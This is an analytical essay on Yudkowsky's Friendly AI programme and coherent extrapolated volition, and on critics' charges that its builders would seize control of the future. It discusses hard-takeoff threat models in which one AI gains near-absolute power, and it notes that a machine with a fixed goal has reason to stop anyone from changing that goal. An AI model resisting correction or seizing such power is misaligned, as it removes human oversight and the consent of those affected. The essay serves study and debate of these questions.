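# How Friendly AI's builders answered the charge that they would seize the future

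## Friendly AI and the charge against its builders

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a very powerful artificial intelligence whose goals are good for humanity, and for the research programme that aims to build one. Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, developed the idea from about 2001 at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Institute studied the problem and also ran its own project, hoping to build a Friendly AI before anyone less careful built a powerful AI. Critics objected that this amounted to a plan for taking over the world. They argued that the builders (the programmers, their funders and the organisation behind them) would be deciding the future for everyone else, and that good intentions did not obviously excuse this.

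### Why the first such machine might decide the future

The charge only makes sense if one expects an AI to improve very quickly. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design document, Yudkowsky (2001) expected this of the first AI able to rewrite its own code, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next. He called the fast version a hard takeoff, which would last "weeks or hours" rather than months or years.

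Yudkowsky planned around a hard takeoff partly out of engineering caution, though he also thought it was the most likely outcome. To be prudent, someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the traffic they expect, while the bridge's engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. On this view, the designer of a safe AI should, like the engineer, prepare for the fastest and strongest machine.

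At the end of the takeoff, one AI, and so one project, would be far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky supposed that the AI would soon develop nanotechnology, machinery that builds things on the scale of molecules, and would then hold, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". No rival laboratory, court or army could correct it. The argument depends more on this lead than on the takeoff's exact speed. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) allowed that a takeoff lasting two years would support the same argument.

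Yudkowsky thought the technology would create this potential power whatever goals the AI was given, and that only how the AI would use it remained open. Some people held that a truly friendly AI would never acquire so much power. He answered in 2001 that they were confusing the possession of physical power with the exercise of social power. He argued that a rule against accumulating power makes sense for humans because they evolved a tendency to abuse it, but that an AI need not share this tendency. As an illustration, he described an AI that acted as an operating system for all the matter in human space. Under it, harming someone without their consent would be as impossible as violating the conservation of momentum, and people could otherwise do as they liked.

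In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom later called such a machine a sovereign, meaning an AI with an "open-ended mandate" to act on the world at large, whose aims may be sweeping and may take a very long time to achieve. He contrasted it with a genie, which carries out one command and then waits for another. The difference affects who holds power. A genie's owner keeps giving orders, so the rest of the world can at least ask who the owner is and what restrains them. Because a sovereign doesn't wait for orders, its builders can influence it mostly before they switch it on, which is why so much of the argument about Friendly AI concerns the starting instructions.

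### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) for those instructions. CEV is roughly what humans would want in common if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wish to be. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduced the idea with an example about a man called Fred and two boxes.

Fred wants a diamond. It is in box B, but he guesses wrongly and asks for box A. A helper who knows where the diamond is and hands him box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Fred decided on box A, but in a plain sense he wanted box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky called what Fred wants in this sense his *volition*. To get from the decision to the volition, the helper has to extrapolate by imagining a Fred who knows where the diamond is and working out what that Fred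 would choose. With two boxes, this step is so short that people take it without noticing.

CEV takes the same step over a much greater distance. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and he is asked what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. He would need years of education to answer, and would have to settle moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Things other than ignorance can also separate people from their volitions. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In truth Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at his plan if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, because it conflicts with Fred's own wish to be a better person.

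The AI would make predictions of this kind about everyone alive, six billion people when Yudkowsky wrote, including how they would influence one another as they learned and matured. It would then look for wishes the extrapolated people agree on. A strong and settled wish among 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference among 60 per cent. Where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI should keep the options open. If human wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail "visibly and safely".

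Yudkowsky offered CEV as an initial dynamic rather than a finished constitution. It is the first procedure the AI follows to work out what people would want, and it may later replace itself. People might choose a different AI, a legislative procedure, a constitution, or no such machine at all, in which case the AI would shut itself down in an orderly way. The programmers therefore need a starting point good enough to find out what people would choose, but they do not have to get every detail right. Yudkowsky had drafted rules for how much agreement the AI should need for how much action. Before the paper was out, he decided that these rules might make the starting point too hard to revise, so he kept them in the text but no longer treated them as a required part of the initial dynamic.

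The paper described a goal but contained no engineering, and Yudkowsky added that he might scrap the whole idea within a year. He also gave a warning that is in tension with the proposal. In everyday life, he wrote, a person should not act on a friend's extrapolated wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. He would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred himself protested. Yudkowsky answered that an AI is not a human and calls for different precautions, but a reader who finds this answer inadequate could use his warning to start a case against the builders.

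### Three charges that sound like one

The charge that Friendly AI's builders "would take over the world" can mean at least three things. It can mean that they would serve themselves by having the AI favour them, their friends or their employer. It can mean that they would impose their own values on everyone, perhaps sincerely and without benefiting themselves. Or it can mean that they would take power that nobody gave them, regardless of how they used it.

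Someone can be guilty of one of these accusations without being guilty of the others. A programmer who writes a preferred bill of rights into the AI, and asks for nothing in return, has imposed values without self-dealing. A project that ran CEV exactly as Yudkowsky described it might do neither and still have made the decision without asking anyone. A world government with a mandate from every voter would have the authority it needed, but could use it to benefit its own officials. A good answer to one accusation may therefore leave the others unanswered, so it matters which of them the critics made.

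Yudkowsky anticipated part of this charge. The FAQ at the end of the 2001 document includes the question "Who are you to decide what 'Friendliness' is?", to which he answered, "Absolutely nobody!" He wrote that once the AI had matured, there would be no reason for its programmers' morality to weigh more than anyone else's. His reply addresses the AI's values but doesn't explain what would give the Institute the right to start it.

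### Whose interests the AI would serve

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, worried less about the programmers' self-interest than about that of whoever would be paying them. Hibbard (2003) argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (SIAI is the Singularity Institute) that the corporations and governments that build the largest AIs will decide what those AIs value. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. Individual researchers might well make the breakthroughs, and many of them would want everyone to benefit. But the wealthy organisations would hire the researchers, buy their results or read them in the open literature, and a government might seize the work. He said the most powerful AIs would exist on five-billion-dollar computers, not on the five-thousand-dollar ones on researchers' desks.

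Hibbard thought that "only a strong public movement driving government regulation" could force such organisations to protect the interests of all humans. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development, much as the state already restrains companies from selling dangerous products or polluting. This contradicted the Institute's position. Yudkowsky had written in 2001 that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle the problem, and that he expected any rules from Congress to be "completely unworkable". Hibbard replied that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. He also argued that the Institute's guidelines were open to abuse, because they relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously and left programmers to choose the values that would guide the AI's early learning. A rich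 organisation could fill those gaps to suit itself and still say that it had followed the guidelines.

After the Institute responded, Hibbard (2005) acknowledged in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (the title uses an older name for CEV) that CEV had removed some of the vagueness. He now complained that the theory "discounts pre-singularity politics", meaning the struggle over AI before any superintelligence exists. As he read it, the Institute's unstated plan was to build AI before anyone else, and he found it hard to imagine a small group beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. If it did, he argued, the US government would take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. He said the government had treated George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, in just this way after Davida filed a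 patent application for an encryption device in 1977. Yudkowsky intended CEV to fail safely if the AI found no common will to act on. Hibbard asked what would then prevent somebody else from building a superintelligence by other means.

The Davida case is weaker support than Hibbard needed, since he acknowledged that a flood of cryptography publications followed and that the government more or less gave up trying to suppress them. His forecast about who would build AI has held up better, as large companies, including Google, now make the most capable systems. If Hibbard was right about this, the personal modesty of the Institute's programmers mattered little, because the interests to worry about were those of whoever would own the machine.

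Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, aimed the accusation at the builders themselves. He and Yudkowsky argued about hard takeoff, or "foom" in slang, in blog posts in November and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and their comments. On 9 December, Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's vision as a small team of geniuses making a God to rule everyone. He wrote that the creators would probably tell this God to "love themselves, their descendants, their associates, and their values". Hanson gave no argument for this prediction, and Yudkowsky protested that the post was not even a poor representation of his views.

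### Sincere values and the taking of power

The last item on Hanson's list, that builders may have an AI promote their values, differs from the rest because the builders could be entirely unselfish and still do harm. Hibbard had made this point in 2003. He wrote that the Institute's supporters reminded him of the Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to act in humanity's best interests while showing contempt for ordinary humans, and that such movements always lead to misery when they get power. "Always" is a strong claim to base on one comparison, but the worry doesn't depend on it. Sincere builders can still be wrong, and after a hard takeoff nobody could correct their mistake. Hanson's own version was that even an AI with impartial aims would be pursuing aims that its builders had picked.

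Hibbard's other phrase from 2003, "contempt for the democratic process", concerns permission. Hanson took this objection furthest. In a post of 29 November 2008, he argued that people can frame any large new technology as a total war, and that this framing is self-fulfilling, because a total war exists once a substantial group believes it does. Yudkowsky answered the next day that a single dominant decision-maker need not harm anyone. Hanson replied in the comments that telling the world you are building an AI that will take it over "sounds to me like a declaration of total war".

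In the same comment, Hanson granted that the builders might seek the largest possible coalition, plan for the AI not to favour them or their allies, and reasonably feel that rival projects had forced them to act. He still held that the taking-over step "sure sounds like total war to me". So he was prepared to drop the accusation of self-interest, but not the one about power. He added that, given Yudkowsky's assumptions, he might well join the coalition.

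Yudkowsky objected to the term "total war". Hanson had defined it as refusing all cooperation and devoting every resource to the fight, but Yudkowsky said the Friendly AI project "has yet to stab a single person in the throat". Hanson did not much care which words they used. He said an ant might regard a human footstep as total war even if the human was hardly trying. His practical concern was that if new AIs cannot in fact take over easily, a project that announced a plan to do so could provoke serious conflict and gain nothing.

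Hanson and Yudkowsky were also worried about different failures. On 5 December Hanson had distinguished *project* friendliness, which is about how the winners of a race to build AI will treat the losers, from *product* friendliness, which is about whether the AI will turn on its creators. When he asked which was the main concern, Yudkowsky chose product friendliness "without the tiniest trace of hesitation". He saw the pressing danger as a machine that killed everybody, including its makers, and the politics of the project seemed a distraction by comparison. But all three charges against the builders are about the project, and would apply even if the machine worked perfectly.

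Hanson returned to the subject on 11 December, in a comment under *What I Think, If Not Why*. He wrote that Yudkowsky might expect the world to be grateful, but many people would see the attempt "as an act of war against them". Hanson was predicting how people would react, and he could be right even if their reaction was mistaken. Four days later Yudkowsky asked him what he would do with unlimited power. Hanson imagined a ring of power on a pedestal with a dozen people standing around it. If no deal was possible and somebody was about to grab the ring, he would grab it himself, provided he thought he would use it better. He accepted that the others might consider this an act of war and might kill him before he reached it. Then he told Yudkowsky, "I approve of your working on such plans." He said his only objection was that people who overestimated the chance of a hard takeoff would neglect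 other important futures.

Hanson's comments make a conditional charge. If a hard takeoff is coming and no bargain is available, someone will end up with the power, and he did not blame a person for preparing to be that someone. If no hard takeoff is coming, as he believed, announcing the plan invites a needless fight. Quoting only the phrase "declaration of total war" makes him sound more hostile to the project than he was. Although he approved of the planning, he still expected those left out to resist, and his approval did not mean that other people had agreed to the builders' power.

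### The four answers

Yudkowsky and his colleagues gave essentially four replies to the charge, most of them already present in the 2004 paper or the 2008 debate. They never combined these into one defence.

- The builders would not write their own values into the AI or give themselves a larger say than anyone else, which answers the charge of imposing values and, if they keep to it, the charge of serving themselves.
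- An AI that starts from everyone's extrapolated wishes leaves rival groups little to fight over, which answers the suspicion of self-interest and also Hanson's prediction that people would treat the project as an act of war.
- A human, whom Yudkowsky called the Last Judge, could inspect the extrapolated result once and either approve it or stop it, which answers the fear that well-meaning builders would impose their own mistakes on everyone.
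- Someone who has the power to change the world and leaves everything as it is has also made a choice about the future, which answers the charge of taking a power that nobody gave.

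## Refusing to write the programmers' own values into the AI

The builders' first answer was that they would not choose the AI's values. In the 2004 paper on CEV, under the heading "Avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind", Yudkowsky wrote that programmers are ordinary people who "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". The extrapolation would therefore give a programmer's wishes the same weight as those of any other living person. The programmers would write a procedure for finding out what people would want, without adding moral principles of their own.

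Yudkowsky applied the second rule to his own politics. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he described himself as strongly individualistic, and said that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than him and acted on his behalf. He pictured a good superintelligence setting up a world with better rules, fading into the background like the laws of nature, and vanishing once nobody needed it. But he said he was "barred from programming any such consideration directly into a Friendly AI". For the same reason, he could not program in libertarianism, socialism or the aim of making people happy.

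### Why a procedure and not a list

Yudkowsky was arguing against proposals he often met, which claimed that an AI needs only a few moral principles. He called these the "Four Great Moral Principles" and complained that their inventors never asked what would happen if the principles were wrong.

Yudkowsky argued in part that a short list of values leaves too much out. Suppose everything a person cares about could be written as a sum, U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + …, where x is a possible future and each term scores it on one thing, such as safety or liberty. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, so let the sum have 245 terms. Programmers who write ten commandments give the AI ten functions, V₁ to V₁₀, as copies of the first ten terms. The copies will be inexact, and the AI will go wrong wherever they differ from the originals. It will also ignore U₁₁ to U₂₄₅, and so give up any amount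 of them for a small gain on the first ten. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that sacrifices people's liberty to keep them from harm. He admitted that human minds don't actually run on such functions, which adds a further mismatch.

Under CEV the programmers don't need to know the 245 terms, because the AI would learn them by studying people. It would learn about moral convictions in the same way. If a moral argument would persuade any open-minded listener, it should persuade the extrapolated people too. A programmer who is sure of a principle therefore loses nothing by leaving it out, provided the principle is that convincing and the extrapolation works.

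Yudkowsky later returned to the subject in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Arbital's reference page on the proposal. He considered someone who thinks that the AI should obviously pursue liberal democratic values, and that these values already treat everyone fairly. He asked whether this person might want to adjust the definition after a little more discussion, and whether they would like to be stuck with their first attempt a million years later.

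### Fallibility and fairness

Yudkowsky gave two reasons for the refusal and rarely kept them apart. One is that the programmers may be wrong. He noted that people who were not very old could remember racial segregation on American buses, and he wondered whether his own contemporaries would look like barbarians in a few years. He suggested that sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages, among other practices, might horrify later generations. On Arbital he gave the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle. A moral mistake that a society could otherwise outgrow might become permanent if it were built into a self-improving AI, because a machine with a fixed goal has reason to stop anyone from changing that goal.

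The other reason is that the programmers have no special claim, as Yudkowsky had already said in 2001. This would be true even if their morals were excellent.

Each reason could hold without the other. If the programmers were never wrong about morality, other people could still object that strangers had settled their future. And even if everyone had freely asked the programmers to choose the AI's values, giving them a claim that nobody else has, they might still choose badly.

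The reasons also support different parts of CEV. Fairness explains why the AI should consult everyone, and fallibility explains why it should extrapolate their wishes first. If error were the only worry, the programmers could extrapolate only themselves. Their better-informed selves would correct their mistakes and, if it is right to consult everybody, would decide to do so. Yudkowsky acknowledged this difficulty on Arbital. He had argued against extrapolating animals partly on the ground that, if including them is right, extrapolated humans will choose to include them. He saw that the same argument would let the project's contributors leave out the rest of humanity. If fairness were the only worry, the AI could count everyone's present votes, mistakes included.

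The answer to the critics therefore depends mostly on fairness, because builders who extrapolated only their own values could be as humble as anyone about their own errors and still do what Hibbard and Hanson feared.

The claim that an AI's builders have no special standing needs defending, since people who make a machine usually have some say over what it does. But that say normally covers only the machine, while this AI's starting goals would affect the future of people who had no part in making it. Building the AI does not obviously give the builders a right to decide that future.

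### A bill of rights

Christian Rovner, whose questions Yudkowsky answered at the end of the 2004 paper, was uncomfortable with a case in which refusing to write in the programmers' values looks dangerous. Yudkowsky had allowed that most of humanity might be selfish even after extrapolation. If 80 per cent were, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent from the process. They might also vote to let anyone with computing power use it as they pleased, including to create conscious beings and torture them. The selfish voters would lose nothing by this rule. A bill of rights in the initial dynamic seems an obvious precaution.

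Yudkowsky refused to write rights into the AI. He argued that someone may perceive a right that holds whatever anybody thinks of it, but an AI can learn of that right only from the people who perceive it. If the extrapolated majority does not recognise the right, writing it in gives the minority power over the majority. Rovner said that he wanted the minority to have power only over themselves. Yudkowsky answered that this was also a design for the whole world, because it would commit everyone to a system of separate individual wills.

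Yudkowsky thought that humanity could move from a collective starting point to an individualist one but could not move back, since separately extrapolated individuals would have no way to rewrite the rules for all of them. With an individualist start, an AI that extrapolated only a six-month-old's own wishes might turn it into something other than a human adult, because the infant has no wish to become one. That expectation comes from its genes and parents. Yudkowsky had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest unwanted interference, but he was no longer sure. He conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a starting point that allowed coercion.

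He guessed that whatever replaced the initial dynamic would contain a bill of rights, possibly a permanent one. But he called himself "not that wise" and expected that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Even so, leaving out a sound right can also be a grave mistake, and seven good rights with three bad ones might be better than none.

His position looks stronger when we consider whether humanity could repeal the list. A majority intent on cruelty would repeal it if they could, so the list would protect nobody in the case that worried Rovner. If repeal were impossible, a few programmers would have bound everyone permanently to the three mistaken rights.

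Fairness to the people the AI consults does less to protect the tortured beings, who do not exist yet and so have no vote. Yudkowsky recognised this on Arbital, where he asked how fairness to a selfish majority could take priority over fairness to the artificial people the majority would hurt. The safeguard he offered Rovner in 2004 was a Last Judge, or whatever other check the theory of Friendly AI turned out to require.

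### Giving more weight to the wise and kind

Samantha Atkins, another questioner, suggested that a rare individual or a small group might have a better vision than the collective, perhaps even the one most people would come to share once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replied that CEV already tries to work out what people would decide if they were wise enough. An AI that gave extra weight to the wise and kind would need a definition of wisdom and kindness. If the programmers wrote it, they would be "taking over the world by proxy". He also did not think the AI should defer to people who judged themselves wise.

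Yudkowsky allowed that the AI could take its definition of wisdom from humanity. It could ask what people would mean by wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then put the same question to those improved selves, and repeat this until the answer stopped changing. It could not start by asking the wisest people, because it would need a definition of wisdom to find them. If an extrapolated majority decided to give the wise more weight, the AI would do so, although Yudkowsky strongly disliked the idea and said it "smacks of disenfranchisement". He also doubted that the extra weight was necessary, because if the best people alive were not good enough to decide the future, the AI would have to extrapolate them further, and it could do the same for everyone else.

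The paper is not consistent on this point. In an earlier passage, Yudkowsky considered what the programmers might do if CEV produced a result so bad that they stopped it. They could try again with an idealised generic human pushed towards altruism, or with an imaginary civilisation of varied people in the "99% niceness bracket". Someone would have to define niceness, presumably the programmers.

Yudkowsky thought the programmers should have about three attempts, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. The figure is log₂ 3, the information in a choice among three equally likely options. It doesn't measure how much the options differ, so a choice between two starting points is one bit even if one leads to a good world and the other to a terrible one. Yudkowsky called it gerrymandering to search for a solution that suited the programmers especially well, but he thought going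 past three attempts might be better than letting humanity perish. He therefore refused to select people by their virtues on the first attempt, but was less strict about this after a failure.

### Hanson's objection and the pie

Hanson thought that even impartial aims would be the builders' own. In his comment under *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that a man can love Suzy, or kind, pretty, funny women in general, or whichever woman a panel of judges selects. Each love is more abstract than the last, but "even very meta loves are loves". Likewise, he argued, an AI that followed the outcome of a process that considered many people's wants would be acting on its builders' love of that process, though he allowed that this might be a superior love.

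Yudkowsky replied that the word "love" suggests wanting a particular thing directly, the way he might like cookies. He said he wanted everyone's considered wishes carried out because he was trying to be fair, not because he had a peculiar appetite for it. In his view, someone who volunteers to divide a pie into three shares does show that they value fairness, but is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes the whole pie. He added that, by Hanson's reasoning, one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who wanted democracy.

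The pie came from *The Bedrock of Fairness* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a dialogue published that July about three people who find a blueberry pie in a forest. Yancy thinks a fair division gives each of them a third. Zaire claims half. Xannon looks for a procedure that combines their different ideas of what is fair. They end the dialogue roughly where they started. In the comments, Yudkowsky said he was addressing people who ask him "Friendly to who?" or object that he gets to say what "Friendly" means.

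Xannon's approach, which averages everyone's proposals, shows why a procedure can't accept every opinion about fairness at face value. If Xannon and Yancy each propose equal thirds and Zaire, speaking last, proposes to take the whole pie, Zaire gets (1/3 + 1/3 + 1)/3, or five ninths, so the rule rewards whoever makes the most extreme claim. One reader noticed this and suggested that the other two each claim as much as Zaire does, which brings everyone back to a third.

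Equal division has problems too. Another reader pointed out that nobody thinks it fair to give every person on Earth the same amount of insulin. Someone else asked why Zaire shouldn't divide himself in half, collect a quarter of the pie with each half, and merge again. The designers of a procedure for combining everybody's wishes would have to decide what people should have equal amounts of, and who counts as one person, before they could run it.

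Hanson was right on the main point. Impartiality is a value, and the builders would be imposing it on people who reject it, such as someone who thinks one nation should rule the rest. Yudkowsky more or less granted this when he said that the person dividing the pie values fairness. But the pie comparison does answer the charge that the builders would favour themselves, because a builder who takes one share is different from one who takes everything. Any aim that builders give an AI will in some sense be theirs, so this fact alone is no reason to prefer one aim to another.

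This answer works less well against the objection to the programmers' power, since a person who divides a pie equally has still taken charge of it. One commenter responded to the Washington example by pointing out that Washington personally crushed the Whiskey Rebellion, in which farmers resisted a tax imposed by the new government. The dialogue also simplifies the problem by putting all three claimants in the same clearing, where they can argue, whereas most of humanity would have had no part in the decision to use CEV.

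### The choice of a starting point

Yudkowsky never said that CEV would remove the programmers' influence. In 2004 he wrote, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The programmers supply the first definition of what people want, and that definition may affect which better one the AI finds.

He explained this with the idea of an attractor, a state that a process settles into once it comes close enough. The extrapolated people might revise a starting definition until they had no wish to change it further, but a different starting definition might lead them to a different final version that satisfied them just as well. Each version would be the best by its own standard, so people would have no reason to switch from one to the other.

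Yudkowsky suggested that a CEV might survey the possible starting and finishing points to see whether one obviously stood out. If none did, the survey could not break the tie impartially, because the CEV conducting it would already be based on one of the candidates. He responded to that possibility with "okay. Whatever", as long as people ended up with a nice place to live.

Chance would also affect the future. A bird singing at the programmers' window might change it, and so might a novel. Yudkowsky had begun thinking about this approach after reading Greg Egan's *Diaspora*, and he joked that people could blame Egan for the next billion years. Programs often start from an arbitrary number called a random seed, and the choice of seed might make somebody ruler of Australia. Since nobody could tell which seed would do it, he saw little point in fighting over the choice. He proposed rolling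 thirteen dice to pick the seed and then auctioning the dice on eBay.

Yudkowsky's general answer was that the programmers' choices would make huge differences whether they liked it or not, but that "there is no need to be a jerk about it". This is a good reply to a common reaction to CEV described on Arbital, which is that the builder will decide how to combine people's wishes, so any claim to a higher justice is sophistry. He replied that someone who reasons this way might as well declare himself God-Emperor of the Universe. A person who can't avoid having influence can still look for the least selfish and least inconsiderate way to use it. Giving everyone a volcano lair because you think volcano lairs are neat isn't selfish, but it is inconsiderate to people who don't want one.

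The random seed is an easy case by this standard, because nobody could fairly accuse programmers of choosing a seed to serve themselves if they cannot predict what it will do. A definition of "knew more" is harder, because the programmers may be able to foresee some of what it will favour. Arbital concedes that even such terms "seem complicated and value-laden". No version of CEV is neutral in the sense of having no values built in, but decent programmers can aim for neutrality in the sense of giving their own wishes no preference over other people's. Several definitions might meet that condition and lead to different futures, though, and the programmers could not choose between them on the basis of good manners alone.

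Yudkowsky's argument about individualism also helps somewhat to answer the charge, since it favours a starting point that people can later undo. But this works only if the starting point leaves enough power to those who would want to undo it.

In 2023 he acknowledged an objection that shows how badly an apparently fair starting point could fail. Arbital had compared CEV to Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates bargain over decisions and can use more of their limited influence on the ones they care about most. In Bostrom's original proposal, if the delegates reached no deal, one of them would be chosen at random to be dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this fallback gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants to harm others.

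Suppose that people bargain over the future, and that if they fail to agree, one person chosen at random becomes dictator. One per cent of people would like to create a hell for everybody but themselves, anyone else would create a heaven, and the hell is 100 times as bad as the heaven is good. If an empty future is worth 0, heaven +1 and hell −100, then an ordinary person can expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 when bargaining fails, which is slightly worse than an empty future. Ordinary people would therefore do better to hand over all of humanity's resources in return for a promise not to create the hell. The 1 per cent could take the entire future even though the rule gives every person the same chance of becoming dictator.

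Yudkowsky agreed with the criticism in a note added to the Arbital page. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that it probably wasn't a good move for unenhanced humans to try it anyway. His argument from fallibility applies to procedures as well as principles. He had refused to write ten rights because he expected at least three to be wrong, and he had no strong reason to expect fewer mistakes in ten clauses of a procedure. A CEV that can rewrite itself may recover from some of those mistakes, but it might not recover from this one, because the people with the most reason to change the rule would already have bargained away their power to do it.

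## Asking what advice you would give if your own name were removed

Builders who want to be fair still need a way to tell a fair starting point from one that only looks fair to them. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that they test this by asking what they would advise somebody else to do in their position. He used one version of the test against people who claim the world for themselves, and a more elaborate version on himself.

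### Dennis and the deleted name

Suppose a man called Dennis thinks fairness means that he should own the world, and so objects to CEV as unfair. Critics raised such cases to show that no proposal can satisfy everyone. Yudkowsky asked the critics whether they, as third parties, wanted the programmers to listen to Dennis, rather than trying to argue Dennis out of his view. They could recommend any policy except one that favoured themselves, because he would "delete your name from any advice you give me".

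A completely selfish critic would most like the programmers to give him the world. That advice no longer helps him once his name is removed from it. A general rule of obeying whoever claims the world would probably benefit Dennis or some other claimant, so the critic would do better to advise the programmers to ignore all such claims. Even selfish people therefore have a reason to side against Dennis if they cannot take his place.

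Yudkowsky complained that objectors always spoke on Dennis's behalf. If they had made a proposal of their own, they would have had to defend it too. That is a reasonable reply to someone who argues only that people will disagree, but it does not answer Hibbard, who proposed public regulation of AI, a plan with nobody's name in it.

Deleting names therefore rules out Dennis's position, but it doesn't single out CEV. A world vote, an equal share of resources for each person, and a ban on building the machine would all pass the same test. Yudkowsky needed a further argument for extrapolation.

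### The al-Qaeda programmers

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote an AI. He first answered that the AI would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, because the terrorists would fail at the technical problem. He thought well-meaning researchers at universities and companies were more likely to build one first, with an equally deadly result.

He made it a question about values by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who could solve the technical problem. They want to reduce Israel and the United States to ash and subordinate women to men, but they know they are not wise, and they dread spoiling a future in which Islam spreads across the galaxies.

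One of them suggests imagining that an atheist American Jew is writing a superintelligence, and asking what advice would stop even him from ruining the future of Islam. They should follow that advice themselves, "for we too are sinners". A colleague would tell the American to study the Qur'an and carry out what he finds there. Another replies that the American would never agree, and might misread it if he did. They need a rule that could rescue someone from a fundamental error he doesn't know he is making, since they may be making one too. To persuade the American, they could point out that he would want them to follow the same rule.

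Yudkowsky then put himself in the American's place and asked what he would tell terrorists who honestly wanted to avoid a disaster. He said that he followed that advice himself. He thought the terrorists would tell him to distrust his present self and extrapolate a Yudkowsky who knew more and had grown up further. They would also tell him to include the rest of the world, in case this improved Yudkowsky still carried his old mistakes. They would have preferred to include only Muslims but could not expect him to accept that.

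The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The builders of a powerful AI may be badly wrong about what is good, in ways they cannot see.
2. Other builders, whose values they abhor, could be in the same position and just as afraid of being wrong.
3. A rule that protects builders from errors they cannot see must be one they would also want those others to follow.
4. The others would reject any rule that favours the first builders' own people or creed.
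5. The best rule that remains is to extrapolate the wishes of everyone.
6. The builders should therefore extrapolate the wishes of everyone.

### Whether the adviser must doubt himself

The al-Qaeda argument works only on people who doubt themselves. A programmer who is certain that the Qur'an is true, and that he understands it, sees no reason to adopt a rule against hidden errors. The Dennis argument also works on people who doubt nothing, but only because they are advisers who couldn't seize the world anyway.

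The argument also requires the programmer's doubt to be deep. If he worried only about misreading the Qur'an, he could extrapolate a council of Muslim scholars. He would extrapolate all of humanity only if he accepted premise 3, that he should follow the rule he would prescribe to his enemies, and he could reasonably reject it. Someone can think that al-Qaeda should extrapolate all of humanity, because humanity is better than al-Qaeda, but that a well-chosen group would be better still, and so see no need to follow the same rule himself.

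The al-Qaeda programmers would say the same about their own well-chosen group, and feel just as sure. That is a reason to distrust the feeling of certainty, although it doesn't show that everyone's moral judgement is equally bad. People can compare surgeons by how many of their patients survive, but they have no similar way to settle who is the better judge of values.

Premise 5 is weaker. Most people who had to advise al-Qaeda programmers would tell them to stop, and the programmers would say the same to the American, so that advice favours neither side. Yudkowsky leaves it out by supposing that both are already writing a superintelligence, so he could show at most that extrapolating everyone is the best way to go ahead. Whether stopping would be better depends on what other people would then build.

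### Rules that favour someone without naming him

A rule can favour a person or group without naming them. Weighting people's wishes by piety would suit al-Qaeda, and weighting them by wealth would suit the rich. Dennis could measure his neighbours, find that he is the tallest man in his village, and then ask the programmers to give the world to the tallest man there.

The al-Qaeda version excludes many of these rules because it requires advice that an opponent could accept. When Atkins proposed giving the wise more say, Yudkowsky asked whether anyone would want al-Qaeda's programmers to do that with their own definition of wisdom. He expected the terrorists to object just as strongly if he added a bill of rights. But he conceded that al-Qaeda's choice of wise men might turn out all right if the AI extrapolated those men far enough. If so, a good outcome might be possible without including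 everyone, and the reasons for including everyone are safety and fairness.

People could also favour their own side more subtly, through the settings of the extrapolation. Yudkowsky called an extrapolated wish short-distance if the person would readily agree once somebody explained it, medium-distance if agreement would take long education and argument, and long-distance if the present person would find it incomprehensible. The terrorists in his example worry that only a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they ask for medium distance, even against muddled short-distance opposition. The setting sounds neutral, but they chose it because they expect everyone to have accepted Islam by then. An atheist might choose the same setting because he expects religion to have faded.

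### Whether a confident believer would accept the result

So the terrorist and the atheist can agree on a procedure while each expects it to prove him right, though at least one of them will be wrong. A believer who is sure that better-informed people would share his faith gives up nothing by agreeing. Another believer might think that faith comes from grace and that clever people argue themselves out of it. To him, extrapolating people who know more and think faster would look like a way of losing souls. He also believes that he already has advice from someone wiser than any extrapolated human, so if he were cautious, he would turn to scripture instead.

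Yudkowsky saw that the agreement might break down if either side learned the result in advance. If al-Qaeda's programmers had to appoint a Last Judge, he would advise them to add many safeguards, because "I don't want them to discover that we'll all end up as atheists". He preferred that they keep imagining Islam triumphant, so that they would not be tempted to meddle. By his own test they would want the same of him, so each side would hope that the other committed itself before learning the result.

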